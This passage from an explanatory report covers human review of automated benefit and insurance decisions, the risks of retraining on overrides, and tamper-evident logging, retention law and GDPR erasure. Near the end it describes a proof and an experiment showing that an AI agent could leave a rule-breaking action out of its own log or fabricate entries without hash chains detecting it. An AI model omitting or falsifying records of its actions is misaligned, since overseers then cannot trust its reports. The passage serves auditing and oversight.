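Readers may be able to infer little from a high reversal rate about the cases nobody appealed. For example, KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that American insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

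Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 were appealed and insurers overturned 93 of them. Nobody appealed the other 885. If every decision on appeal was right, between 93 and 978 of the original denials were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure would be about 807. The random sample from 2019 suggests a figure nearer 130. The years and methods differ, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain all of it. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to argue for them.

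A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. Recording what evidence the first reviewer had would help separate these cases from real mistakes, though not always. HHS OIG describes a cancer patient whose insurer denied a scan and approved it five weeks later, after her doctor appealed and sent more information. In a simple log, this reversal would appear to result from new evidence, but the inspectors' physicians found that the original request had contained enough information.

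Appeals can still reveal serious problems with denials. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients appealed 18 percent of denials, and insurers overturned 95 percent of those, or at least 17 percent of all denials. Insurers overturned 97 percent of the appealed denials by naviHealth, the company whose staff reportedly had to keep close to an algorithm's estimates. The report doesn't show which denials involved the algorithm.

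Reversal rates also vary with the insurer and the treatment. KFF found that Kaiser overturned 51 percent of appealed denials and Centene 95.5 percent. The American Hospital Association reports that some rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14 to 86 percent. A low rate can mean that the first decisions were good or that the insurer upholds denials it should reverse, and a regulator that punished high rates would encourage insurers to uphold bad denials. Insurers don't yet have to report these figures by type of treatment, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, so outsiders can't easily see where the problems are.

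Appeals are more useful for finding causes than for estimating rates. One insurer in the 2022 inspection looked into a refused physiotherapy payment of $108 and found that its system had failed to send the claim to a person and so had chosen the wrong tax number for the clinic. The same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. After each reversed decision, the city can likewise search its records for other cases with the same rule, software version and reason. It can also turn the reversed decision into a new seeded case.

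### Retraining the system on overrides

Developers often want to use reviewers' decisions to improve the software, since each override appears to correct an error. The ICO warns that reviewers' mistakes can then introduce errors that the AI system would not otherwise have made.

The final decisions contain 39 errors per thousand with reviewer A and 79 with reviewer B, compared with 50 for the software alone. The danger is greater if the developer trains the software only on the overrides, believing that these are the informative cases. Then 19 of A's 49 training examples are wrong, as are 39 of B's 49.

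Approvals can also be unreliable training data. If a reviewer clicks "agree" on everything, the software trains on its own outputs as if a person had confirmed them, and learns to repeat its mistakes with more confidence.

Random mistakes may partly cancel out in a large training set, but consistent ones don't. Suppose reviewer B distrusts self-employed applicants and wrongly rejects many of their claims. After retraining, the software rejects similar claims itself, with high confidence because such claims were consistently rejected in its training data. Fewer of them reach a reviewer, and B agrees with the software's decision on those that do. Her override rate falls and the software appears to have improved, while more self-employed people lose their benefits.

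To prevent this, the city should train only on cases where outside evidence or a third reviewer has confirmed the answer. It should also test each new version on a separate set of cases with independently established answers, including cases that no rule escalated, and put it into use only if it beats the old version. The ICO recommends having a way to re-review or overturn decisions in case a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. For training data, this means recording which decisions went into each version, so that the developer can remove that reviewer's decisions and retrain.

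The same problem arises without machine learning when managers use overrides to decide which warnings to keep. Poly and colleagues suggest revising the alerts for which experts found most overrides appropriate, such as those about allergies and duplicate prescriptions, so that doctors are interrupted less. But a hospital that looked only at how often doctors overrode alerts might also switch off the kidney warnings in its outpatient clinics, even though the experts in Cho and colleagues' study thought doctors should have heeded most of the such warnings they overrode.

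## Keeping a record of overrides that cannot be quietly changed

Override rates and catch rates are only as reliable as the records used to calculate them, and the organisation that keeps those records may have a reason to change them. Suppose a caseworker spends 40 seconds on a claim, approves the software's rejection and leaves the reason blank. Six weeks later the applicant complains to a newspaper. The caseworker's manager opens the record, changes "40 seconds" to "14 minutes" and enters "payslip considered" as the reason. In an ordinary database this takes a minute, and the altered record can look just like an unaltered one.

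*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) warns that insiders with high-level access may want to tamper with recorded history, so its design assumes that nobody can trust the organisation that keeps the log. Laws on human review can add to the temptation. For example, a Colorado employer that has to show how carefully its managers read applications would benefit from fabricating review notes. Honest edits can also remove evidence, as when a caseworker corrects a wrong date and erases the only sign that her decision relied on it.

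### One claim in four entries

In an append-only record, staff correct a mistake by adding an entry that points to the old one. In an invented example, a woman claims housing benefit, and the wage register still lists a cleaning job she has left.

| Entry | What it records | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Machine rejection, 2 March** | Income over the limit, including €900 a month from cleaning | – |
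| **2. Escalation, 2 March** | Register and documents differ by more than a tenth, so the claim goes to a caseworker | Entry 1 |
| **3. Override, 5 March** | Award of €200 a month. The job has ended, but her brother pays €150 a month for a room | Entry 1 |
| **4. Reversal on appeal, 20 April** | Award of €290 a month. The brother moved out in December | Entry 3 |

Entry 4 gives the woman's current award, and entry 3 still shows what the caseworker decided and why. If the city kept one row per claim and overwrote it, the row would now read "award, €290 a month". An auditor couldn't tell that the software had wrongly rejected the claim or that the caseworker had got the amount wrong.

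The pointers keep the history in order, but they don't stop a manager from editing entry 3. The city also needs a way to detect such edits.

### Hash chains

A log can use hashes as fingerprints for its entries. SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to write two different texts with the same fingerprint, so changing even a comma in an entry gives it a different one.

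In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the method for computing fingerprints, such as SHA-256, and h(i) is the fingerprint that the software stores with entry i. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of an earlier fingerprint. Because h(4) depends on h(3), which depends on h(2), and so on, the last fingerprint depends on every entry in the log.

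Suppose the manager edits entry 3 to hide the caseworker's mistake. With invented four-character fingerprints, an auditor who recalculates the chain would see this:

| | Stored in the log | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **h(1)** | 3f7a | 3f7a |
| **h(2)** | b210 | b210 |
| **h(3)** | 88e4 | 1d6e |
| **h(4)** | c95d | 70ab |

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, includes a check that reports the first break in the chain of entries, so the auditor knows where to look. The check distinguishes an altered entry from a gap in the numbering or a wrong link to the previous entry.

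This catches accidents and clumsy edits, but a manager with full control of the database can get around it. He can change entry 3, recalculate h(3) and h(4), and store the new values, and the log would then pass every internal check. The method is public, and a computer can recalculate a million later fingerprints in seconds.

Deleting the latest entries is even easier. Entries 1 to 3 already form a valid chain, so the manager can remove entry 4 without recalculating anything. *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its check would accept an empty log.

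### Lodging the latest fingerprint with an outsider

The city can make changes to the log detectable by sending the log's latest fingerprint and number of entries to an outsider, such as an ombudsman, every night. If the manager rewrites entry 3 in May, the log will no longer produce the fingerprint that the ombudsman received on 20 April. If he deletes entry 4, the log will have fewer entries than the number the ombudsman received.

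*BioFirewall* (2026), which screens genetic designs for biological risks, uses a similar check against a fingerprint and entry count held elsewhere. It also lets the operator calculate the chain with a secret key, so someone who can edit the database but lacks the key can't produce a valid replacement. The key protects the city from a single dishonest administrator who doesn't have it, but it doesn't protect applicants if the city's managers control both the database and the key.

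The ombudsman receives only 64 characters and a number, so he learns nothing about any applicant. But somebody has to check the log against those values. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody audits it, because a dishonest keeper can safely alter anything it knows nobody will check.

Entries are also unprotected until the city next sends a fingerprint. If it sends one each night, a manager could rewrite a morning decision that afternoon. This matters little for most complaints, which arrive days or weeks later. But with the messages about danger described earlier, a child may be hurt within hours of a wrong decision, so the city should send fingerprints for those much more often.

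The outsider should have no stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of CloudTrail, an Amazon service that protects cloud logs with fingerprints but requires users to trust Amazon. That trust may be reasonable in a dispute between a city and an applicant, but not in one with Amazon itself. The outsider could also be a timestamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the time. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, recommends *qualified* timestamps under the EU's eIDAS regulation. These carry a legal presumption of integrity, so a party that disputes one has to show what is wrong with it.

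A dishonest city could still keep two versions of its log and send the fingerprint of one to the ombudsman and the fingerprint of the other to a court. Each version would look valid to the person checking it. To prevent this, the recipients have to compare fingerprints, or the city has to publish a single fingerprint where everybody can see it. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing it in a newspaper, which would be very hard to alter afterwards.

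### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

The woman may want to check for herself that the log contains the override. In a hash chain, the city would have to give her a fingerprint for every later entry, to connect her entry to the fingerprint the ombudsman holds. Crosby and Wallach calculate that this would take an average of 40 million fingerprints, or about 800 megabytes, for a random entry in a log of 80 million.

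A *Merkle tree* combines the fingerprints in pairs instead. For the woman's four entries, the software would calculate:

- F1, F2, F3 and F4, the fingerprints of the entries;
- F12 = H(F1, F2) and F34 = H(F3, F4);
- root = H(F12, F34).

The city files the root with the ombudsman. To prove that the log contains entry 3, the city gives the woman the entry, F4 and F12. She calculates F3 from the text of the entry, combines it with F4 to get F34, and combines that with F12 to get the root. If her result matches the root the ombudsman holds, nobody has changed entry 3 since the city filed the root.

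This proof needs two fingerprints for a log of four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of 2²⁰ entries, slightly over a million, needs 20. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints take up 640 bytes, and they don't reveal any other applicant's details. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes for an entry in a log of 80 million.

The ombudsman can also check that the city has only added entries. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The new root is then H(old root, F5678), where F5678 is the combined fingerprint of the four new entries. The city supplies F5678, and the ombudsman combines it with the old root he already has. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes need a few more fingerprints, but he never needs the log itself.

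All this takes very little computing. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. The invented city makes 10,000 decisions a day, so even at four entries per decision, the prototype could record a day's entries in about 23 seconds.

#### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of Merkle trees for public record-keeping is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A bank, for example, can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested, which may belong to an impostor. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for AI agents, says the system now protects billions of certificates.

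Browsers such as Chrome also reject a new certificate if it doesn't come with signed promises from log operators to include it, which gives issuers a strong reason to log their certificates. A city could similarly make a benefit rejection ineffective unless the letter includes a receipt from the log. But benefit decisions are private, so only the applicant and a few auditors could look for suspicious ones, whereas anyone can search public certificates.

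### Access controls and write-once storage

*Access controls* limit who can edit a record. They are cheap and stop most staff from making changes, but an administrator can usually bypass them. *Write-once storage* prevents any change to a record after it is saved, often until a set date. It can help the woman more than fingerprints can because it preserves the original text, while a broken hash chain may show only that somebody changed it.

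In a presentation of their paper, Crosby and Wallach note that the security of write-once storage depends on the equipment operating correctly. If software enforces the write-once rule on ordinary disks, an insider with full privileges and physical access to the disks may be able to get around it.

Fingerprints can't stop a city from destroying its log. If it did, the ombudsman could prove that a log of a certain length once existed, but he couldn't recover the caseworker's reasons. It is sensible to keep a write-once copy of the log elsewhere to preserve the entries, and to give the log's fingerprints to an outsider so that they can be used to check whether anyone has tampered with it.

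### True entries, real reviews and missing cases

An intact log shows that nobody has changed an entry since the city lodged its fingerprint, but the entry may have been false from the start. If a caseworker writes "employer phoned" without phoning anyone, the hash chain will preserve the false entry.

The log also does not show that a reviewer thought about the case. Cigna could have kept an intact hash chain of its doctors' denials even though they reportedly took an average of 1.2 seconds each. The chain would still have been useful, because nobody could later have changed a recorded review time from 1.2 seconds to 12 minutes without detection.

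Cases that never entered the log are harder to find. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and lodged fingerprints can't establish that a log is complete. Two AI agents could have identical logs even though one followed its rules and the other broke a rule once and left that action out. The entries, signatures and fingerprints would be the same for both, so no test of them could tell the agents apart.

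The paper also cites an experiment in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain revealed none of them, but a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28. The test was small and appeared in a preprint, though the proof does predict that the chain would miss omissions.

Claims about review are much easier to disprove than to prove. If a city says that a person reviewed every rejection, one rejected applicant whose case nobody opened would disprove it. Even ten million valid log entries can't prove it, because unreviewed cases may be missing from the log.

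#### Comparing the log with an independent count

To find missing cases, the city needs a count that doesn't come from the log. Suppose its online portal gives every claim a consecutive number before the decision software receives it. If the portal numbers 10,000 claims and the log contains only 9,988 of those numbers after the deadline for deciding them has passed, auditors can look for the 12 missing claims by number. Some applicants may have withdrawn, but the log should record withdrawals too.

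The decision software must not be able to assign or reuse claim numbers. If the same program numbers the claims and writes the log, it can omit a claim from the log without leaving a gap in the numbering.

The company that prints the city's letters can provide another count. Suppose it printed 2,140 rejection letters and the log also contains 2,140 rejections. The totals would still match if five rejections were missing from the log and five others appeared twice, so auditors should also compare the claim numbers. If they can't compare them all, they can choose 300 letters at random and look for each one in the log. If they find all 300, the share of missing rejections is probably below 1 percent.

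A claim can also appear in the log without the human review it should have had. The insurer that examined a refused $108 physiotherapy payment found that its system had failed to send the claim to a person. The city can look for such failures by rerunning its escalation rule on the stored claims and checking that every claim the rule sends to a caseworker has a review entry. This would reveal, for example, if somebody had switched the rule off for a week to clear a backlog.

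Some omissions are accidental. For example, a computer might send a decision and then crash before saving the record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this problem with a prototype that issues receipts for recorded AI policy decisions and tests whether the records survive. The city could reduce accidental and deliberate omissions by setting its letter system to print a decision only after the log has safely stored the entry. Counts and receipts still can't be used to identify people whom a clerk talked out of applying.

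### How long the law requires organisations to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Developers, under Article 19, and deployers, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to other laws such as those on data protection.

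None of the three articles requires a hash chain or any other specific protection against alteration. They also concern logs that the AI system generates automatically, so they may not cover the reasons a caseworker types into a separate program. Article 12 is stricter about remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. An auditor could then check whether two people had confirmed the match, but not whether they had done so separately.

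The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. The woman's appeal took less than seven weeks, but a court case could easily last longer than six months. Article 26 also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so a city would find it hard to justify deleting logs while applicants could still appeal.

Colorado law requires deployers to keep records for at least three years after the date of the decision, and developers for at least three years after creating the record. If a developer writes a notice about a software update in January 2027, and an employer uses that version to reject somebody in December 2029, the developer could delete the notice in January 2030, but the employer has to keep its own records until December 2032. The employer should therefore save a copy of the notice when it arrives.

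Colorado's statute requires records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", such as version numbers and lists of changes. It doesn't require companies to protect these records from alteration. But an employer that relies on a manager's notes to show independent review will want to prove when she wrote them, and lodging a digital fingerprint of the notes with a third party would help.

Companies may also struggle to find the records they have. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover particular AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

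#### The securities industry's rule

American securities law has addressed this problem for much longer. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers. From 1997 it required them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 firms have been able to use an audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and must let the firm recreate the original record. The woman's four entries are similar, because a correction leaves the earlier decision intact.

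Firms must keep some records for six years and others for three, and the records must be easily accessible for the first two years. An outside party or a designated executive must also promise to give regulators the records if the firm fails to do so. A law on AI decisions could require a similar promise, because an intact log doesn't help an applicant if the city refuses to release it.

A secure archive protects only the records that reach it, and Rule 17a-4 has not ensured that all of them do. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in penalties because employees had discussed business in text messages on their personal devices and the firms had not preserved most of those messages.

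#### Standards and prototypes for AI

Standards exist for some of the components, including timestamps and Certificate Transparency. International standards bodies have also begun work on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. The designs for AI decisions are less mature. *BioFirewall*, for example, lets an operator store fingerprints elsewhere but doesn't run a service for storing them. *Right to History* said in February 2026 that nobody had yet used transparent logs to audit AI agents' actions at the operating-system level.

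Chaturvedi and colleagues report that organisations using language models routinely lack a traceable record of how the system produced an output. They also found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring how well they work, so there is little evidence of how often tamper-evident logs catch altered decisions or whether they deter tampering. A city could still start without waiting for new research, by keeping a write-once copy of its existing log and sending a nightly message to an ombudsman.

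### Deleting personal data from an append-only log

An append-only log preserves everything, but the GDPR requires organisations to correct inaccurate personal data and delete personal data they no longer need. Correction is the easier requirement to meet. Entry 1 shows that the software counted €900 a month from a cleaning job as the woman's income. The figure was wrong, but the entry accurately records what the software did, and she may need it to prove her case. The city can leave the entry in place if it clearly marks the correction and makes sure no other system uses the €900 as her current income.

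The right to erasure also has exceptions, including for legal obligations and legal claims, so the city can usually keep the entries while it needs them for an appeal or an audit. If the city deletes entry 3 once it no longer needs it for those reasons, nobody can recalculate h(3) from its text, and the deletion may look the same as tampering.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, deals with a similar problem in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is a hash-chained record, usually with copies on many computers. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to blockchains that one organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB says its remedies may be useful there too. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports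 that the final text differs very little from the April 2025 draft.

The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. If a blockchain was designed without a way to delete data, an organisation may have to delete the whole chain. *Right to erasure*, a report by the German technology site heise, quotes the EDPB draft's advice to consider deletion as early as the design phase.

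#### Storing the details separately

The EDPB prefers to keep personal data outside the chain. In the city's case, the log would contain a random reference number and a *keyed* fingerprint of each decision, calculated with a secret key. An ordinary database would hold the woman's name, her income and the caseworker's reasons. When the retention period ended, the city would delete the file and the key. The fingerprint would stay in the log, so auditors could still verify the entries around it.

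The key is necessary because someone can work out a short piece of information from its ordinary fingerprint. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, so a computer can calculate all their fingerprints in minutes and see which one matches. If the fingerprint was made with a secret key, nobody can do this without the key.

A keyed fingerprint still counts as personal data while the city holds the key. Even after the city deletes the key, other details in the entry, such as an exact time and an unusual award, might identify the woman. The city would also have to delete the list that links reference numbers to applicants.

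#### Destroying an encryption key

Alternatively, the city could encrypt the details in the log and destroy the key when it no longer needs them. Each claim would need its own key, because destroying a shared key would make everyone's details unreadable.

*aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents of old entries, keeps the rest of each row, and adds an entry recording what it did. The chain still works because its fingerprints don't cover the encrypted text directly. *aiAuthZ* describes this as a way to erase personal data while keeping proof of every decision and its outcome. But if the remaining row connects an outcome to the woman, the city has not erased all her personal data. The EDPB accepts that an anonymised record may lose all its meaning and remain only so that people can verify the other records.

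The EDPB also warns that encrypted data is still personal data, and that someone may eventually break the encryption. This is a reason to prefer separate storage, especially if other organisations hold copies of the log, because the city can delete a file from its own database but can't recall encrypted copies it has already sent out.

A dishonest manager can't edit entry 3 without detection, but under either method he might hide a mistake by deleting the file or its key and saying that the retention period had ended. The city should therefore set the deletion date when it writes the entry, block deletion while a complaint is open, and record who carries out each deletion.

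Crosby and Wallach's tree can help auditors check deletions because each branch can store information about the entries below it. If the city attached a deletion date to every entry, each branch would show the latest date among its entries. Once that date had passed, the city could delete the whole branch and keep only its fingerprint and the date. An auditor could then confirm that every entry in the branch had been due for deletion, without seeing what the entries contained.

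A smaller office could start a new log each year and delete the old one, along with its files and keys, when the last retention period in it ends. This is hard on a public blockchain because many people hold copies, but a city that runs its own log can do it. Before deleting the old log, the city would have to copy any case still under appeal into the new one, with a proof that the copy matches the old entries.
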